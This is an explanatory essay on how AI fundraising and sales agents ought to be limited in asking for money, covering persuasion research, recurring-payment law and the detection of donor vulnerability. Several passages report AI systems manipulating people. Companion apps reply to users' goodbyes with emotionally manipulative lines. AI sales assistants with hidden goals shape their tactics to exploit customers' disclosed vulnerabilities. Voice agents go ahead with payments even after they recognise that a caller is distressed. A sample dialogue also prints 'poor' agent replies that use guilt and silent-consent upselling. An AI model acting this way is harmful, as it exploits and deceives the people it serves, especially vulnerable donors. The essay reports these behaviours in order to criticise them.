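Rule 8.3.4 of the code bars a charity from asking for money more than three times in a single call, so a caller could ask for £20, then £10, then £5. The code also requires fundraisers to accept a request to end an interaction. A person can therefore prevent further asks after the first by saying they want to go, but someone too polite to say so may hear all three. The code sets no numerical limit for chats, texts or emails. Its general rules still apply there, including the bans on undue pressure and unreasonably persistent approaches and the duty to justify how often a charity contacts people.

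Three asks in one call is too many for an agent. It has none of the embarrassment that might stop a human caller, so it will make all three on every call if its instructions allow it. Over 10,000 calls, that could mean 20,000 asks to people who had already declined at least once.

Some evidence also suggests that people say yes to a second request partly because refusing again is unpleasant. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014) had 19 Stanford students ask 285 strangers to fill in a one-page questionnaire. Whatever the answer, the students then asked the same people to post a letter, which a separate group had rated as about equally large a favour. The questionnaire request succeeded with 33% of the strangers, and 43% of those who refused it agreed to post the letter. The students had expected only 18% of the refusers to agree. At these rates, out of 100 strangers,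 33 would agree to the first request and about 29 more to the second.

Newark and colleagues argue that people agreed to the second request because refusing twice is uncomfortable. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the main result, because it comes from questionnaires in which people remembered one favour and imagined another. The strangers were also already walking towards the post office, so posting the letter may have been an easier favour than its rating suggests.

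A fundraiser could use the same study to defend asking again. In another of its questionnaires, people who imagined refusing one favour said they would then be somewhat more likely to agree to the next. A refusal evidently doesn't prove that someone is ungenerous or dislikes the cause. Some people who decline to give £20 would gladly give £5, and an agent that stops asking after the first refusal would deny them the chance.

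This is a good argument for mentioning smaller gifts, but the agent can do that in its first ask. If it says then that any amount is welcome, a person who wants to give £5 can say so, and a person who says no has turned down small gifts too. Asking again gives that person no new option and makes them refuse a second time.

An agent should stop asking after one clear no, and should ask at most twice in a conversation. The second ask is for people who hesitated or who objected only to the amount. An operator that adopts this rule may raise less than a competitor that asks three times, and nobody has measured how much less for an AI agent. It will lose some gifts that people would have been happy to make, but also those they would have made only to end the conversation.

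A shop needs a slightly different rule. A customer who says "no, it's too wide" has rejected one sofa but may still want another, so the agent can show a narrower one. A customer who says "No, I'm just looking" has given the agent no reason to suggest something else. Which?'s *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act and Consumer Protection Regulations* warns that British traders who "fail to take no for an answer" commit an offence. The earlier regulations, in *Commercial practices which are in all circumstances considered unfair* (2008), banned persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email "or other remote media", a phrase broad enough to include a chat window.

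### Counting asks over weeks

The operator should count asks per person and per appeal, across every channel and every agent it runs. If the limit reset with each new conversation, an agent that writes to the same donor for months could ask twice on Monday and twice more on Thursday. Any message that invites a payment counts as an ask, including a reminder or a video that ends with a donation button.

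Two asks per appeal is a sensible limit here too. After a refusal, the agent should wait for a different appeal and leave a decent gap, perhaps three months, though that figure is a judgement the charity may have to justify. After two unanswered asks in a row, the agent should stop asking until the person writes back.

Research gives some support for waiting before asking again. A 1984 meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that opening with an excessive request made people more likely to grant a smaller one only if the smaller one followed quickly. The pressure created by the first refusal apparently fades. But when people had first agreed to a small request, its effect on their response to a larger one did not depend on the delay. Someone who signed a petition in May may therefore still be more willing to donate in July, so the record should include what people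 agreed to as well as what they refused.

### Raising or restructuring the ask

Meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, show that most of these tactics have small effects. They usually report the size of the effect as a correlation, r, where 0 means no effect. If half of all the people asked said yes, an r of 0.14 would mean that roughly 57 in 100 agreed when the asker used the tactic and 43 in 100 agreed when the asker didn't.

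Psychologists call making a small request before a large one the foot-in-the-door technique. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* put its effect at r = 0.17 even under the best conditions. *Influences of past moral behavior* (Ferguson, 2024) found a larger effect for requests to help others, of 0.44 standard deviations. That is equivalent to about 61 in 100 people agreeing after a small first request, against 39 in 100 without one. The technique seems to work because people want to stay consistent with their first good deed.

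An agent may ask someone to sign a petition and later ask for money if the petition is worth signing for its own sake and the agent said at the start that it would ask for a donation. It should not invent a quiz or a pledge just to get the person to agree to something before it asks for money.

The reverse tactic, the door in the face, starts with a request so large that most people refuse it, then follows with a smaller one. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found an effect of r = 0.14 on whether people say they will comply, but only 0.08 on whether they actually do. An effect of 0.08 is equivalent to about 54 in 100 people complying with the tactic against 46 without it. The effect on actual compliance was larger for requests for money than for requests to volunteer. SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time* describes a recent successful replication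 that supported the theory that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they owe one in return.

That feeling depends on the person believing that the large request was serious. An agent that asks for £200 to make £20 look modest is faking a concession, so operators should bar the tactic. An agent may still suggest £20 and accept £5 if £20 is an amount the charity would honestly propose to that person.

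Changing a single gift to a monthly one can look trivial, but it costs the donor much more. Someone who agrees to give £10 and then switches to "£10 a month" will give £120 in the first year instead of £10. The agent can offer both options in its first ask, with the yearly total beside the monthly amount. If the person chooses a single gift, the agent should accept it and stop asking. If the charity suggests a monthly gift later, that counts as a new ask.

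Add-ons after agreement exploit people's decision to pay. The CMA's *Unfair commercial practices guidance* uses the term drip pricing for fees that appear as a customer proceeds with a purchase. A shop's agent should include unavoidable charges in the first price it mentions. It may suggest an optional extra once if the customer would plausibly miss it, such as legs for a sofa sold without them. A charity's agent should not add a "small contribution to our costs" after the donor has settled on an amount.

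Guilt after a refusal may be more effective than any of these. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) combined 47 results and found a correlation of 0.26 between feeling guilty and complying. The agent is still barred from using guilt, but the size of the effect matters because an agent that learns only from completed gifts could easily discover the tactic on its own.

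### Pre-ticked recurring payments

The best evidence on pre-ticked boxes comes from American politics. In the autumn of 2020, eight campaigns added a pre-ticked box to their donation pages that repeated each gift every week unless the donor unticked it. *Dark defaults* (Posner, Simonov and colleagues, 2023) compared them with eight campaigns without the box. The share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8% to 10.1% within about a week. The researchers estimate that the box raised an extra $43.5 million by election day, over a tenth of what those campaigns received after adding it.

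The box also led to an extra $2.9 million in refunds. Refunds rose only for the weekly gifts, which suggests that some donors had not meant to make them. In a small pilot test, about half of the people shown a similar box did not notice that it had made them buy something. The box most affected small donors and people who had never set up a weekly gift. Since refunds were only a fifteenth of the extra money, many donors may have been content, or they may never have noticed the gifts or never bothered to claim a refund.

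A chat agent might say, "I'll make that monthly unless you'd rather I didn't." Lawyers call this a negative option, which AGG's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026* defines as treating silence or a failure to cancel as acceptance of ongoing charges. Operators should bar agents from doing this. Before setting up a recurring payment, the agent should state the amount, how often it repeats and how to cancel, and then get an explicit yes to those terms.

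American law on recurring charges and cancellation is unsettled. According to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), the FTC's 2024 rule would have required sellers to get clear agreement to recurring charges and to make cancelling no harder than signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. In March 2026 the agency restarted the process without proposing any text, and asked whether it needed a new rule (Regulatory Oversight, *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking*, 2026). Meanwhile it relies on section 5 of the FTC Act and a 2010 law on online negative options.

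Since 1 October 2026, a New York City rule has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). Charities would do well to copy this even where no law requires it. If an agent can set up a monthly gift in a chat, it should be able to cancel one there too, without asking the donor to reconsider.

### "But you are free to refuse"

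Some respectful wording may raise more money. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments, with 19,528 participants, in which researchers added a phrase such as "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request. The phrase raised compliance by 0.44 standard deviations, an increase as large as Ferguson's foot-in-the-door effect.

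But the result may not be real. Only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias, and their combined effect was 0.11, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. Fillon and colleagues also estimate that very few of the findings would replicate. Still, *Free to Say No* (2017) reports two field experiments in which "feel free to say no" made strangers more willing to complete a survey or lend their phone. The effect seems stronger face to face, so an agent in a chat window should expect little from the phrase.

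An operator can use the phrase whether or not it increases donations, because it is true, would still work if the agent explained it, and makes refusing easier. It becomes a lie if the agent asks again after the person says no.

Telling people how to refuse may help them more than only telling them that they can. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no*, asked students to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter. Some heard only that they could refuse, and others heard that they could refuse by saying "I'd rather not". In the larger of two experiments, with 323 participants, those given the phrase felt freer to refuse (4.83 against 4.51 on a seven-point scale). Slightly fewer of them handed over their phones (78% against 83%), but that difference could be due to chance. The smaller experiment gave similar results.

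Schlund and colleagues suggest that charities might welcome a method that lets donors feel free and loses few gifts. The loss could be larger than their two experiments detected, because the difference becomes statistically significant when they include a pilot study. But anyone who declines because the agent told them how to was probably reluctant already. An agent needs only one short sentence to tell people how to decline: "If you'd rather not, just say 'no thanks'."

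### When the person says goodbye

Some AI products already try to keep people from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

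The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon;
- hinting at something the user would miss;
- implying that leaving would hurt the companion;
- pressing the user to answer a question;
- ignoring the goodbye;
- writing as if the companion could physically stop the user from going.

They then tested five of these tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults, leaving out the one that ignored the goodbye. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of the five tactics. After the neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. They stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages after "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", and stayed for 42 seconds and sent about one message after "Please don't leave, I need you!"

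Measures taken afterwards suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. In 250 conversations, people kept writing after the software ignored their wish to leave and sent a manipulative reply. They said again that they wanted to leave in 75.4% of these conversations, and responded politely or apologetically in 42.8%.

Another experiment found that the hint of something more was just as effective after five minutes of chat as after 15, so an agent doesn't need a long relationship with a donor to use it successfully. The hint also seems unlikely to provoke complaints, so an operator that watched only complaints and opt-outs would miss the most effective of the five tactics. When 1,137 other people read the farewells and imagined using the app, the needy and physically restraining ones made them much more eager to quit, but the hint, "before you go", did not.

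The participants were paid, had no real reason to leave, and lost only time. Nobody has shown that the same lines would get a donation from someone leaving a charity's chat. But a fundraiser has more to gain from an extra minute than a companion app does, because its agent can use that minute to ask again. After a goodbye, a soliciting agent may therefore send only one short farewell, with no question, new information or ask. The only exception is something the person needs to know about a payment they have already started.

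### A conversation with good and poor replies

In the invented dialogue below, a woman called Ruth has just asked the agent on a hospice's website when the hospice's charity shop opens. The agent has answered, and has already told her that it is an AI and may ask for a donation.

When the agent first asks Ruth for a donation, "Can I put you down for £20 a month?" is poor because it assumes a yes and hides the other options. A better version is "Would you like to give to our night nursing appeal? We suggest £20, but any amount helps, once or monthly. If you'd rather not, just say 'no thanks'." Ruth then knows all her options and how to refuse.

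When a hesitant donor asks what the money pays for, the agent should give a specific answer and then wait. For example, it could write, "It pays nurses who visit patients at home between 10pm and 7am." Replying "It keeps nurses beside dying people, so shall we say £20?" is vague and uses her question to ask for money again.

Ruth answers a request for £20 with "That's a good thing to do. £20 is too much for me, though." A good reply is "That's fine. You're welcome to give less, or to leave it." This is the agent's second and last ask, and it doesn't name a figure, so Ruth doesn't have to turn another one down. "Imagine how hard this month is for our patients. Could you stretch to £15?" would be a poor reply because it uses guilt and starts haggling. If Ruth had written "no thanks" instead, the agent should have said "Of course" and not mentioned smaller gifts.

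Ruth decides to give £5, "just the once". A poor agent tries to get more, replying, "Wonderful! £5 a month would do so much more, so I'll set that up unless you object." That would cost her £60 in the first year and treat her silence as agreement. A good agent replies, "Thank you, Ruth. That's £5, and it won't repeat. Here's the payment page."

She pays, then writes, "Done. Please don't email me about this, I get enough already. Bye." The agent should reply, "Thank you. I've taken you off our fundraising list, so you'll get a receipt but no appeals. Goodbye." It should not try to keep her talking with a line like "Before you go, can I tell you about one of our patients?" It should tell her she has been removed only once her name appears on the suppression list. If the update fails, the agent should tell her that a member of staff will remove her, and pass on the request straight away.

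## Recognising that a person may be vulnerable

Ruth understood the request, knew what she could afford and told the agent when to stop. Limits on asking protect people less if they agree to everything without understanding it, or if they understand it but are in the middle of a crisis. An agent that recognised such people could take more care with them. But it can judge only from their words, and sometimes their voice, and most signs of trouble can also have an innocent cause.

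### BRUCE and the signs of difficulty

Fitch, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Vulnerability*, surveyed 1,524 staff who take loan applications by telephone or in person at 18 British lenders. Staff reported that in a typical month they met four customers with serious problems understanding, three with problems communicating, two with memory problems and two who struggled to weigh up information. The researchers devised a checklist called BRUCE, which staff use to watch a customer's behaviour and talk for difficulties with remembering, understanding, communicating and evaluating. The Fundraising Regulator's *Donors in vulnerable circumstances* now suggests the checklist to charities.

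The table adapts the checklist to an agent that asks for money.

| Part | Sign in text | Sign in speech | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Messages stop making sense or change sharply in tone | Crying, slurring, or a second voice supplying answers | Autocorrect, or a television in the room |
| Remembering | Asks the same question again, or forgets having just given | Loses the thread, or cannot recall the amount | Distraction |
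| Understanding | Replies don't fit the questions | Takes a monthly gift for a single one | The agent explained it badly |
| Communication | Types "yes" to everything | Echoes the last option mentioned | A bad line, or a wish to be done |
| Evaluation | Asks the agent to choose, or keeps changing the amount without a reason | Cannot explain a preference for one option | Ordinary indecision |

One sign proves little. For example, a customer may not understand because they have difficulty speaking English, which 44% of the lending staff reported was always or often the reason. The agent mainly learns from a sign that the conversation isn't working, and it can act on that without knowing why, as with the elderly man who said yes to every request.

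The agent can also make signs of vulnerability easier to see by avoiding yes-or-no questions. "Would you like to give once or every month?" is much better than "Shall I make that monthly?", because a person who answers "yes" to the first has shown that they did not understand it.

### The four drivers of vulnerability

BRUCE picks up trouble with making a decision. Someone can decide perfectly well and still be easy to harm, like the widow who wants to give £200 to the hospice where her husband died. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, covers such cases with four "drivers" of vulnerability. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) lists them as:

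- health, including illness, disability and addiction;
- life events, such as bereavement, job loss or domestic abuse;
- resilience, meaning a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks;
- capability, such as low confidence with money or poor literacy, English or digital skills.

The FCA found that 46% of British adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020, and 53% did by October, during the pandemic. It accepts that not all of them are vulnerable. The drivers are therefore more useful as a guide to what people may disclose than as a trigger for drastic action. The FCA also advises firms not to use the word "vulnerable" with customers, and an agent should avoid it too, because few people would like a chatbot to call them that.

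### Disclosure, conversation and inference

An agent's evidence about a person can come from what they disclose, from how the conversation goes, or from data the operator already holds.

Disclosure is the best evidence because the person chose to give it, but most people don't disclose. In a review by the FCA, only four in ten vulnerable customers said they had told their financial provider about their needs, according to CMS's *FCA: Firms' treatment of vulnerable customers review* (2025). Fitch and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 5,500 people with experience of mental health problems, eight in ten of whom had not told their creditors. The most common reason, which 60% gave, was that they didn't know it would make a difference. An agent could give people a reason to speak up by mentioning early that it can slow down or put the details in writing.

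The conversation is the next best evidence, because it concerns this person and this decision, and staff can check the transcript.

Data such as age, postcode and giving history is much weaker evidence because it describes groups. *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad et al., 2026) reports that 11% of older Americans have Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia, so a rule that flagged every older American for dementia would be wrong about nine times in ten.

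### What a payment record can reveal

Giving history is the most tempting of these data, as a case from American politics shows. In 2024, CNN reporters noticed people in federal records who gave small amounts to political groups over and over, and found that many were in their 80s and 90s. Wolf interviewed the reporters in *Behind CNN's investigation on deceptive political fundraising*. The first donor they reached had given more than $400,000 and seemed confused about it. His son told them that his father had dementia and had drained his retirement savings. The team then contacted more than 300 of the biggest elderly donors and their relatives, and collected dozens of similar stories.

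Some of these donors thought they were in a real correspondence. Longreads' *How Elderly Dementia Patients Are Unwittingly Fueling Political Campaigns* (2024) describes Richard Benjamin, 81, who told his children that Donald Trump had invited him to a reception at Mar-a-Lago and worried that he would feel out of place. He got this belief from mass messages, and an agent that answered him by name would presumably have strengthened it.

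In *Hook and Squeeze*, the political scientist Bonica (2026) combined records of more than 300 million donations with ages from voter lists. One 85-year-old man in Ohio had made more than 7,800 donations totalling over $648,000, more than double the estimated value of his home. A 91-year-old woman in a senior living facility had made more than 25,000 donations of roughly $10 each.

Anyone can see without a model that 25,000 donations may be a sign of a problem. But the donation records contained no diagnoses, and CNN's reporters learned about the dementia only by phoning people. Some very frequent donors may be rich enthusiasts. A long donation record is therefore a good reason to check on someone, but it isn't enough to draw conclusions about their mental state.

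An operator can also respond to repeated gifts without guessing who is ill. For example, it could pause all requests after a donor's fifth gift in a month, whether the donor is 30 or 90 years old. Payment companies are in the best position to do this. Nearly all the donors CNN looked at had given through WinRed or ActBlue, so each platform could have spotted patterns across campaigns that no single campaign could see.

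Subtler patterns are much less useful. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine et al., 2025) compared the bank records of 16,742 people who had lost the ability to manage their money with those of 50,226 similar people who, as far as the bank knew, had not. One of the earliest differences was higher spending on charity, which appeared about ten years before someone else registered with the bank to take over the person's finances. The researchers suggest that these people may have received more cold calls because they spent more time at home, or may have forgotten a direct debit and set up another.

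This should worry charities, because it means their donor lists may contain somewhat more people in early decline than would be expected by chance. But it won't help charities identify those people, because in the last five years before registration, the share with payments to animal charities was only 1.1 percentage points higher in the group that lost capacity. Even correctly guessing that someone has memory loss would not settle whether they can make a gift. *The WALLET Study*, which examined older people's bank statements, concluded that its data did not support simply declaring that people with memory loss lack financial capacity.

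### How accurate automated detection is

Researchers have mostly tested detection of cognitive impairment, using recordings of people describing a picture to a clinician. Taherinezhad and colleagues trained language models on transcripts of these recordings and tested them on 71 people, 35 of them impaired. The best model had an F1 score of 0.83 out of 1. F1 combines the share of impaired people who are flagged with the share of flags that are correct. On a second set of 205 people, some with only mild impairment, the best score was 0.82. *DiAbot* cites a chatbot by Maamri and colleagues that detected early dementia from conversation with 85% sensitivity (the share of affected people it flagged) and 88% specificity (the share of unaffected people it did not flag).

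Those good results come from models that researchers had adapted to the task. An operator that asks a general chatbot whether a donor seems to have dementia could do far worse. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* reviews a test of three older chatbots on recordings of 71 people. Overall accuracy ranged from 38% to 54%, and one chatbot, Google's Bard, labelled 58% to 64% of the healthy speakers as having Alzheimer's. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures are out of date, but an operator could still easily make the mistake of relying on a chatbot that hasn't been adapted to the task.

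Detectors can also be less accurate on people whose data wasn't used to develop them. In *LLMCARE*, a detector based on hand-picked features of language scored 81 out of 100 during development and 67 on the final test.

The most useful test for distress and confusion is in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026), which gave 28 voice systems 183 scenarios in which the caller's words stayed the same and only the sound changed. For example, a caller might agree to a payment calmly in one version and sobbing in another. When the sound meant that protection was needed, the systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time. They overreacted on 12% of the calls where nothing was wrong.

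Systems that recognised a caller's state did not always act on it. When the four best systems recognised panic, gasping or grief, they followed the caller's words rather than responding to the caller's state in only 6% of cases. With quieter states such as confusion, resignation, sarcasm and tears over a debt, they followed the words 52% of the time. When one caller sarcastically answered a warranty offer with "Oh absolutely, add that on," all 13 systems that recognised the sarcasm still started the sign-up.

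Donors who are struggling with a call are more likely to sound confused or resigned than panicked, so this weakness is a particular problem for a soliciting agent. A written rule helps. When Mangla told two models what to do if the caller sounded a certain way, the rate of correct actions rose by 17 percentage points on scenarios that hadn't previously stated the rule. Nearly all the voices were synthetic, and reasonable people could dispute some of the "correct" actions, so the exact rates may not carry over to real calls.

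A voice agent that works from a transcript gets even less information. In Mangla's test, the transcription software left out 35 of 36 second voices. Across 150 calls where the clue was how something was said or who said it, the software also left out all the added fillers and repetitions. If a man in the background is telling his mother what to answer and the transcript omits his voice, the agent cannot notice him.

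Some financial firms already use this kind of software. Hogan Lovells' *Good job but keep going* describes a tool that analyses speech during calls and prompts the employee when a customer may be vulnerable. But none of the tests above used real sales or fundraising calls, and none measured how well a system detects financial difficulty. An operator has to measure a detector's errors on its own conversations before relying on it.

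### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when few people are vulnerable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations involve a vulnerable person, and a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, close to the figures for the chatbot that *DiAbot* cites. The detector would correctly flag 40 conversations and wrongly flag 95.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
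| Vulnerable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not vulnerable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector finds 40 of the 50 vulnerable people, but it also flags 95 (10%) of the other 950, so only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are correct. If half of the 1,000 people had been vulnerable, as in the picture-description tests, the same detector would have produced 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, making 89% correct. Flags would therefore be much less reliable in a charity's chat than laboratory results suggest.

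Further evidence can make it much clearer whether a person is vulnerable. Before any flag, the odds that a person is vulnerable are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by 8, because the detector flags 80% of vulnerable people and 10% of others. That gives odds of 8 to 19, the same 30% chance. A second, equally good sign would multiply the odds by 8 again and raise the chance to 77%, but only if the two signs were independent. Often they aren't, because one cause can produce both. A bad line, for example, can make someone ask for repeats and also answer "yes" to everything.

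### How sure the agent should be before it acts

Whether a 30% chance is enough depends on what the agent would do about it. Let p be the probability that the person is vulnerable, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the agent acts on a flag, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. If it doesn't act, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when

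> p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

> p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Here are three possible responses, with the harm of failing to recognise a vulnerable person set at 100. The figures are invented, and an operator would have to justify its own.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Whom it suits in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the terms plainly and don't raise the ask | 1 | 1% | Everyone |
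| Pause and offer a member of staff | 10 | 9% | People with a flag |
| Refuse to take the money | 50 | 33% | Nobody on a flag alone |

A gentle response is justified even when the chance that someone is vulnerable is very low, because a person who didn't need it loses only a few seconds. Refusing a competent adult's money is insulting and takes a choice away from them, so it needs much better evidence than a flag that is usually wrong. The table makes refusal look more justified than it is, because the formula assumes that acting on a correct flag does no harm. Refusal would harm the woman on benefits who wants to give the food bank £3, even if the flag were correct. The fundraising code bars a charity from accepting a gift when it knows or reasonably believes that the person cannot make an informed decision, and a 30% chance that someone is vulnerable in some way is far from enough to support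 that belief.

The formula needs accurate inputs. A model's "80% confident" score is not necessarily a probability, so the operator should check whether about 80% of the people who get that score turn out to be vulnerable. When counting lost donations as a cost of false alarms, the operator should exclude gifts that people would have made only under pressure, because including them raises the threshold.

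### Intrusion, discrimination and misuse

Someone who opens a chat to ask when a charity shop closes has not agreed to be screened for dementia. In the example, the operator would screen 1,000 people to find 40, and would wrongly suspect 95 others. This is a strong objection to any system that tries to infer a medical condition, but a much weaker one to a system that checks only whether the person understands the request, which any decent fundraiser has to do anyway.

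The Fundraising Regulator warns that it could be discriminatory to assume people are vulnerable because of their age or disability, though it always treats under-18s as vulnerable. A detector that doesn't use age can still discriminate unintentionally. If it looks for odd word choices and long pauses, for example, it may flag people who stammer or are speaking their second language. An operator should compare false alarm rates across such groups. If the rates differ, responding gently to the people flagged limits the harm.

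The most serious objection is misuse, because a list of people who find it hard to refuse is worth money. Bonica argues that the frantic style of political appeals already filters donors, putting off savvy ones and keeping those with the cognitive weaknesses that online fraudsters exploit. The woman who gave 25,000 times would rank near the top of any list sorted by responsiveness.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examined how AI assistants with a hidden sales goal treated customers who disclosed a vulnerability, and found that the assistants used a different main tactic for each kind of vulnerability. With customers under financial strain, they presented the cost as a saving or an investment (72% to 77%). With customers who had no one to ask, they offered to be the one the customer could rely on (44% to 46%). The main tactic for each vulnerability was the same in open and closed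 models, so switching developer may not solve the problem.

Operators can reduce the risk with a few firm rules:

- A flag may only reduce pressure. It must never lead to more asks, larger suggested amounts or a different sales argument.
- The flag stays out of donor rankings, marketing lists and any data used to train the agent to raise more money.
- The record describes the help someone needs, such as "wants details in writing", and leaves out any guess about the cause.
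- The flag expires when the conversation ends, unless the person asks the operator to remember it.

These rules cannot hide a disclosure from the agent, because the model that reads "I've just lost my job" also writes the next reply. Keeping the flag in a separate database does not affect that reply, which only training and testing can address.

### Rules on health data and emotion recognition

Data protection law in Britain and the EU gives extra protection to information about health. To use such information, an operator needs both an ordinary lawful basis and a further condition, such as explicit consent. Inferences about health can also be protected. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, considers how certain an inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. A score for "probable dementia" would therefore very likely count as health data, but a note that someone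 asked for the amount to be repeated probably would not. Bereavement and debt are not health data in themselves, though the general rules on personal data still cover them.

British law allows some use of health data without consent to protect people at risk, including those whose illness or disability makes it harder to protect their finances. The use must be necessary for that protection, and there must be a good reason for not getting consent. An operator could not rely on this to choose whom to ask for money. It should carry out a data protection impact assessment before it runs a vulnerability detector on every conversation.

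The EU AI Act adds rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. The rules cover software that infers distress from a trembling voice, but not software that detects the word "crying" in a chat, because typed words are not biometric data. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban doesn't cover customers or donors. Since August 2026, operators that use it have had to tell the people exposed to it. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, so they must meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight once those parts of the Act apply.

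Voice agents can use the tone that a transcript loses, but doing so brings the emotion rules into play. Those rules cover systems whose purpose is to infer emotion, so it is less clear how they treat a general voice model that simply responds to sobbing. An operator that writes "if the caller sounds distressed, stop asking" into the system prompt should assume the rules apply and add a sentence to its opening disclosure.

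### Detecting vulnerability or treating everyone with care

An operator could avoid most of these problems by dropping detection and treating everyone as possibly vulnerable. With the invented weights above, giving all 1,000 people the gentlest response would total 950, or one unit for each person who didn't need it. Giving it only to people with a flag would total 1,095, made up of 95 for the false alarms and 1,000 for the ten people the detector missed. Treating everyone gently gives the lower total as long as a false alarm is weighted at less than about an eighty-fifth of a miss. A worse detector would strengthen the case for treating everyone gently.

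It also needs no health data, creates no list that anyone could abuse, and reaches the many people who never disclose anything. But the argument fails for more expensive responses. Offering a member of staff to all 1,000 people would cost 9,500, compared with 1,950 for offering one only to people who have been flagged, and most charities don't have the staff.

The best approach is therefore probably to treat everyone carefully by default and give more help to people who disclose a difficulty or whose replies show that they aren't following. A limit on how often anyone can give would catch people with the most extreme payment records. Scores based on age, postcode or the sound of a voice add little at present and carry most of the risk.

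## What to do when a person seems vulnerable

Extra help can range from using a shorter sentence to calling the emergency services. A person can come to harm if they get too little help, or lose control of their own decision if they get too much. Rule 5.2.2 of the British fundraising code says a charity must never take advantage of a donor's trust, lack of knowledge, apparent need for care or vulnerable circumstances. Rule 5.2.3 bars gifts from people who cannot make an informed decision, and requires a charity to return a gift if it later discovers that the donor could not make one. Fundraisers should notice signs of difficulty and respond to them, but the Fundraising Regulator doesn't expect them to assess every donor.

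### Eight responses and their triggers

| Response | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and simplify | A repeated question, a muddled reply, or a mention of illness or stress | The agent makes one point per message, in plain words |
| Check understanding | A regular or unusually large payment, or a "yes" that doesn't fit the question | The agent asks the person to describe the payment |
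| Stop asking but keep helping | A disclosed difficulty, such as a lost job or a recent death | The agent drops the ask but can accept a gift the person still wants to make |
| Offer time or a trusted person | The person is upset or rushed, or says someone else handles their money | The agent explains how to come back and takes no payment yet |
| Hand over to a human | A second failed check, a request for a human, or a problem the agent can't solve | The agent introduces the person to trained staff |
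| Decline the payment | Good reason to believe the person can't make an informed decision, even with help | The agent takes no money, and staff review the case |
| Refund | Evidence that the person couldn't make an informed decision when they paid | Staff return the money |
| Safeguarding referral | Signs of abuse or danger to life | The agent alerts the staff member responsible for protecting people from harm |

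The agent doesn't have to work through these steps in order. A mention of suicide calls for an immediate referral, while a confused reply may only mean that the agent's question was unclear.

To check that the person understands, the agent can ask, "I want to be sure I explained that properly. What will you be paying, and how often?" This is better than asking "Do you understand?", because almost everyone says yes to that. If the person's answer is wrong, the agent should explain again in different words and check once more. After a second wrong answer, it should stop and offer to connect them with a human.

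Without the limit of two checks, an agent could keep asking until the person said yes. The FCA describes a lender that telephoned an elderly woman to confirm a loan she had agreed to in her home. She changed her mind over several calls, then said yes, and the lender processed the loan. She turned out to have dementia, and the lender wrote off the debt after her daughter and a lawyer intervened. The lender should have treated her changes of mind as evidence that she might be vulnerable, rather than acting on her last answer alone.

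The same guidance gives a better example, in which an investment company gave pension advice to a man who could not read or write. Over several weeks, it broke the decision into small choices, such as whether he wanted a larger pension or a smaller one with some cash. An agent can do the same by asking whether the person wants to pay once or every month. But a series of small choices can lead someone into a large commitment, so the agent should finish by stating the whole payment and asking for a clear yes.

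### Informed decisions and mental capacity

People can fail to make an informed decision even when they have the mental capacity for it. In its January 2026 guidance, the Fundraising Regulator points out that the way a charity communicates might leave anyone unable to decide properly. A confusing script could therefore leave hundreds of capable donors uninformed, and the charity would need to fix the script.

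An unwise decision does not prove incapacity. Every gift leaves the donor poorer, so if imprudence were proof, the most generous people would lose the right to give first. The Government Debt Management Function's *Debt Management Vulnerability Toolkit for frontline debt management staff* tells staff that "customers are allowed to make unwise decisions" and that they should not guess what is "wrong" with someone. A pensioner who gives a month's income to a donkey sanctuary may do so because she loves donkeys. The agent has reason to worry if the pensioner can't say what the sanctuary does or how much she is giving.

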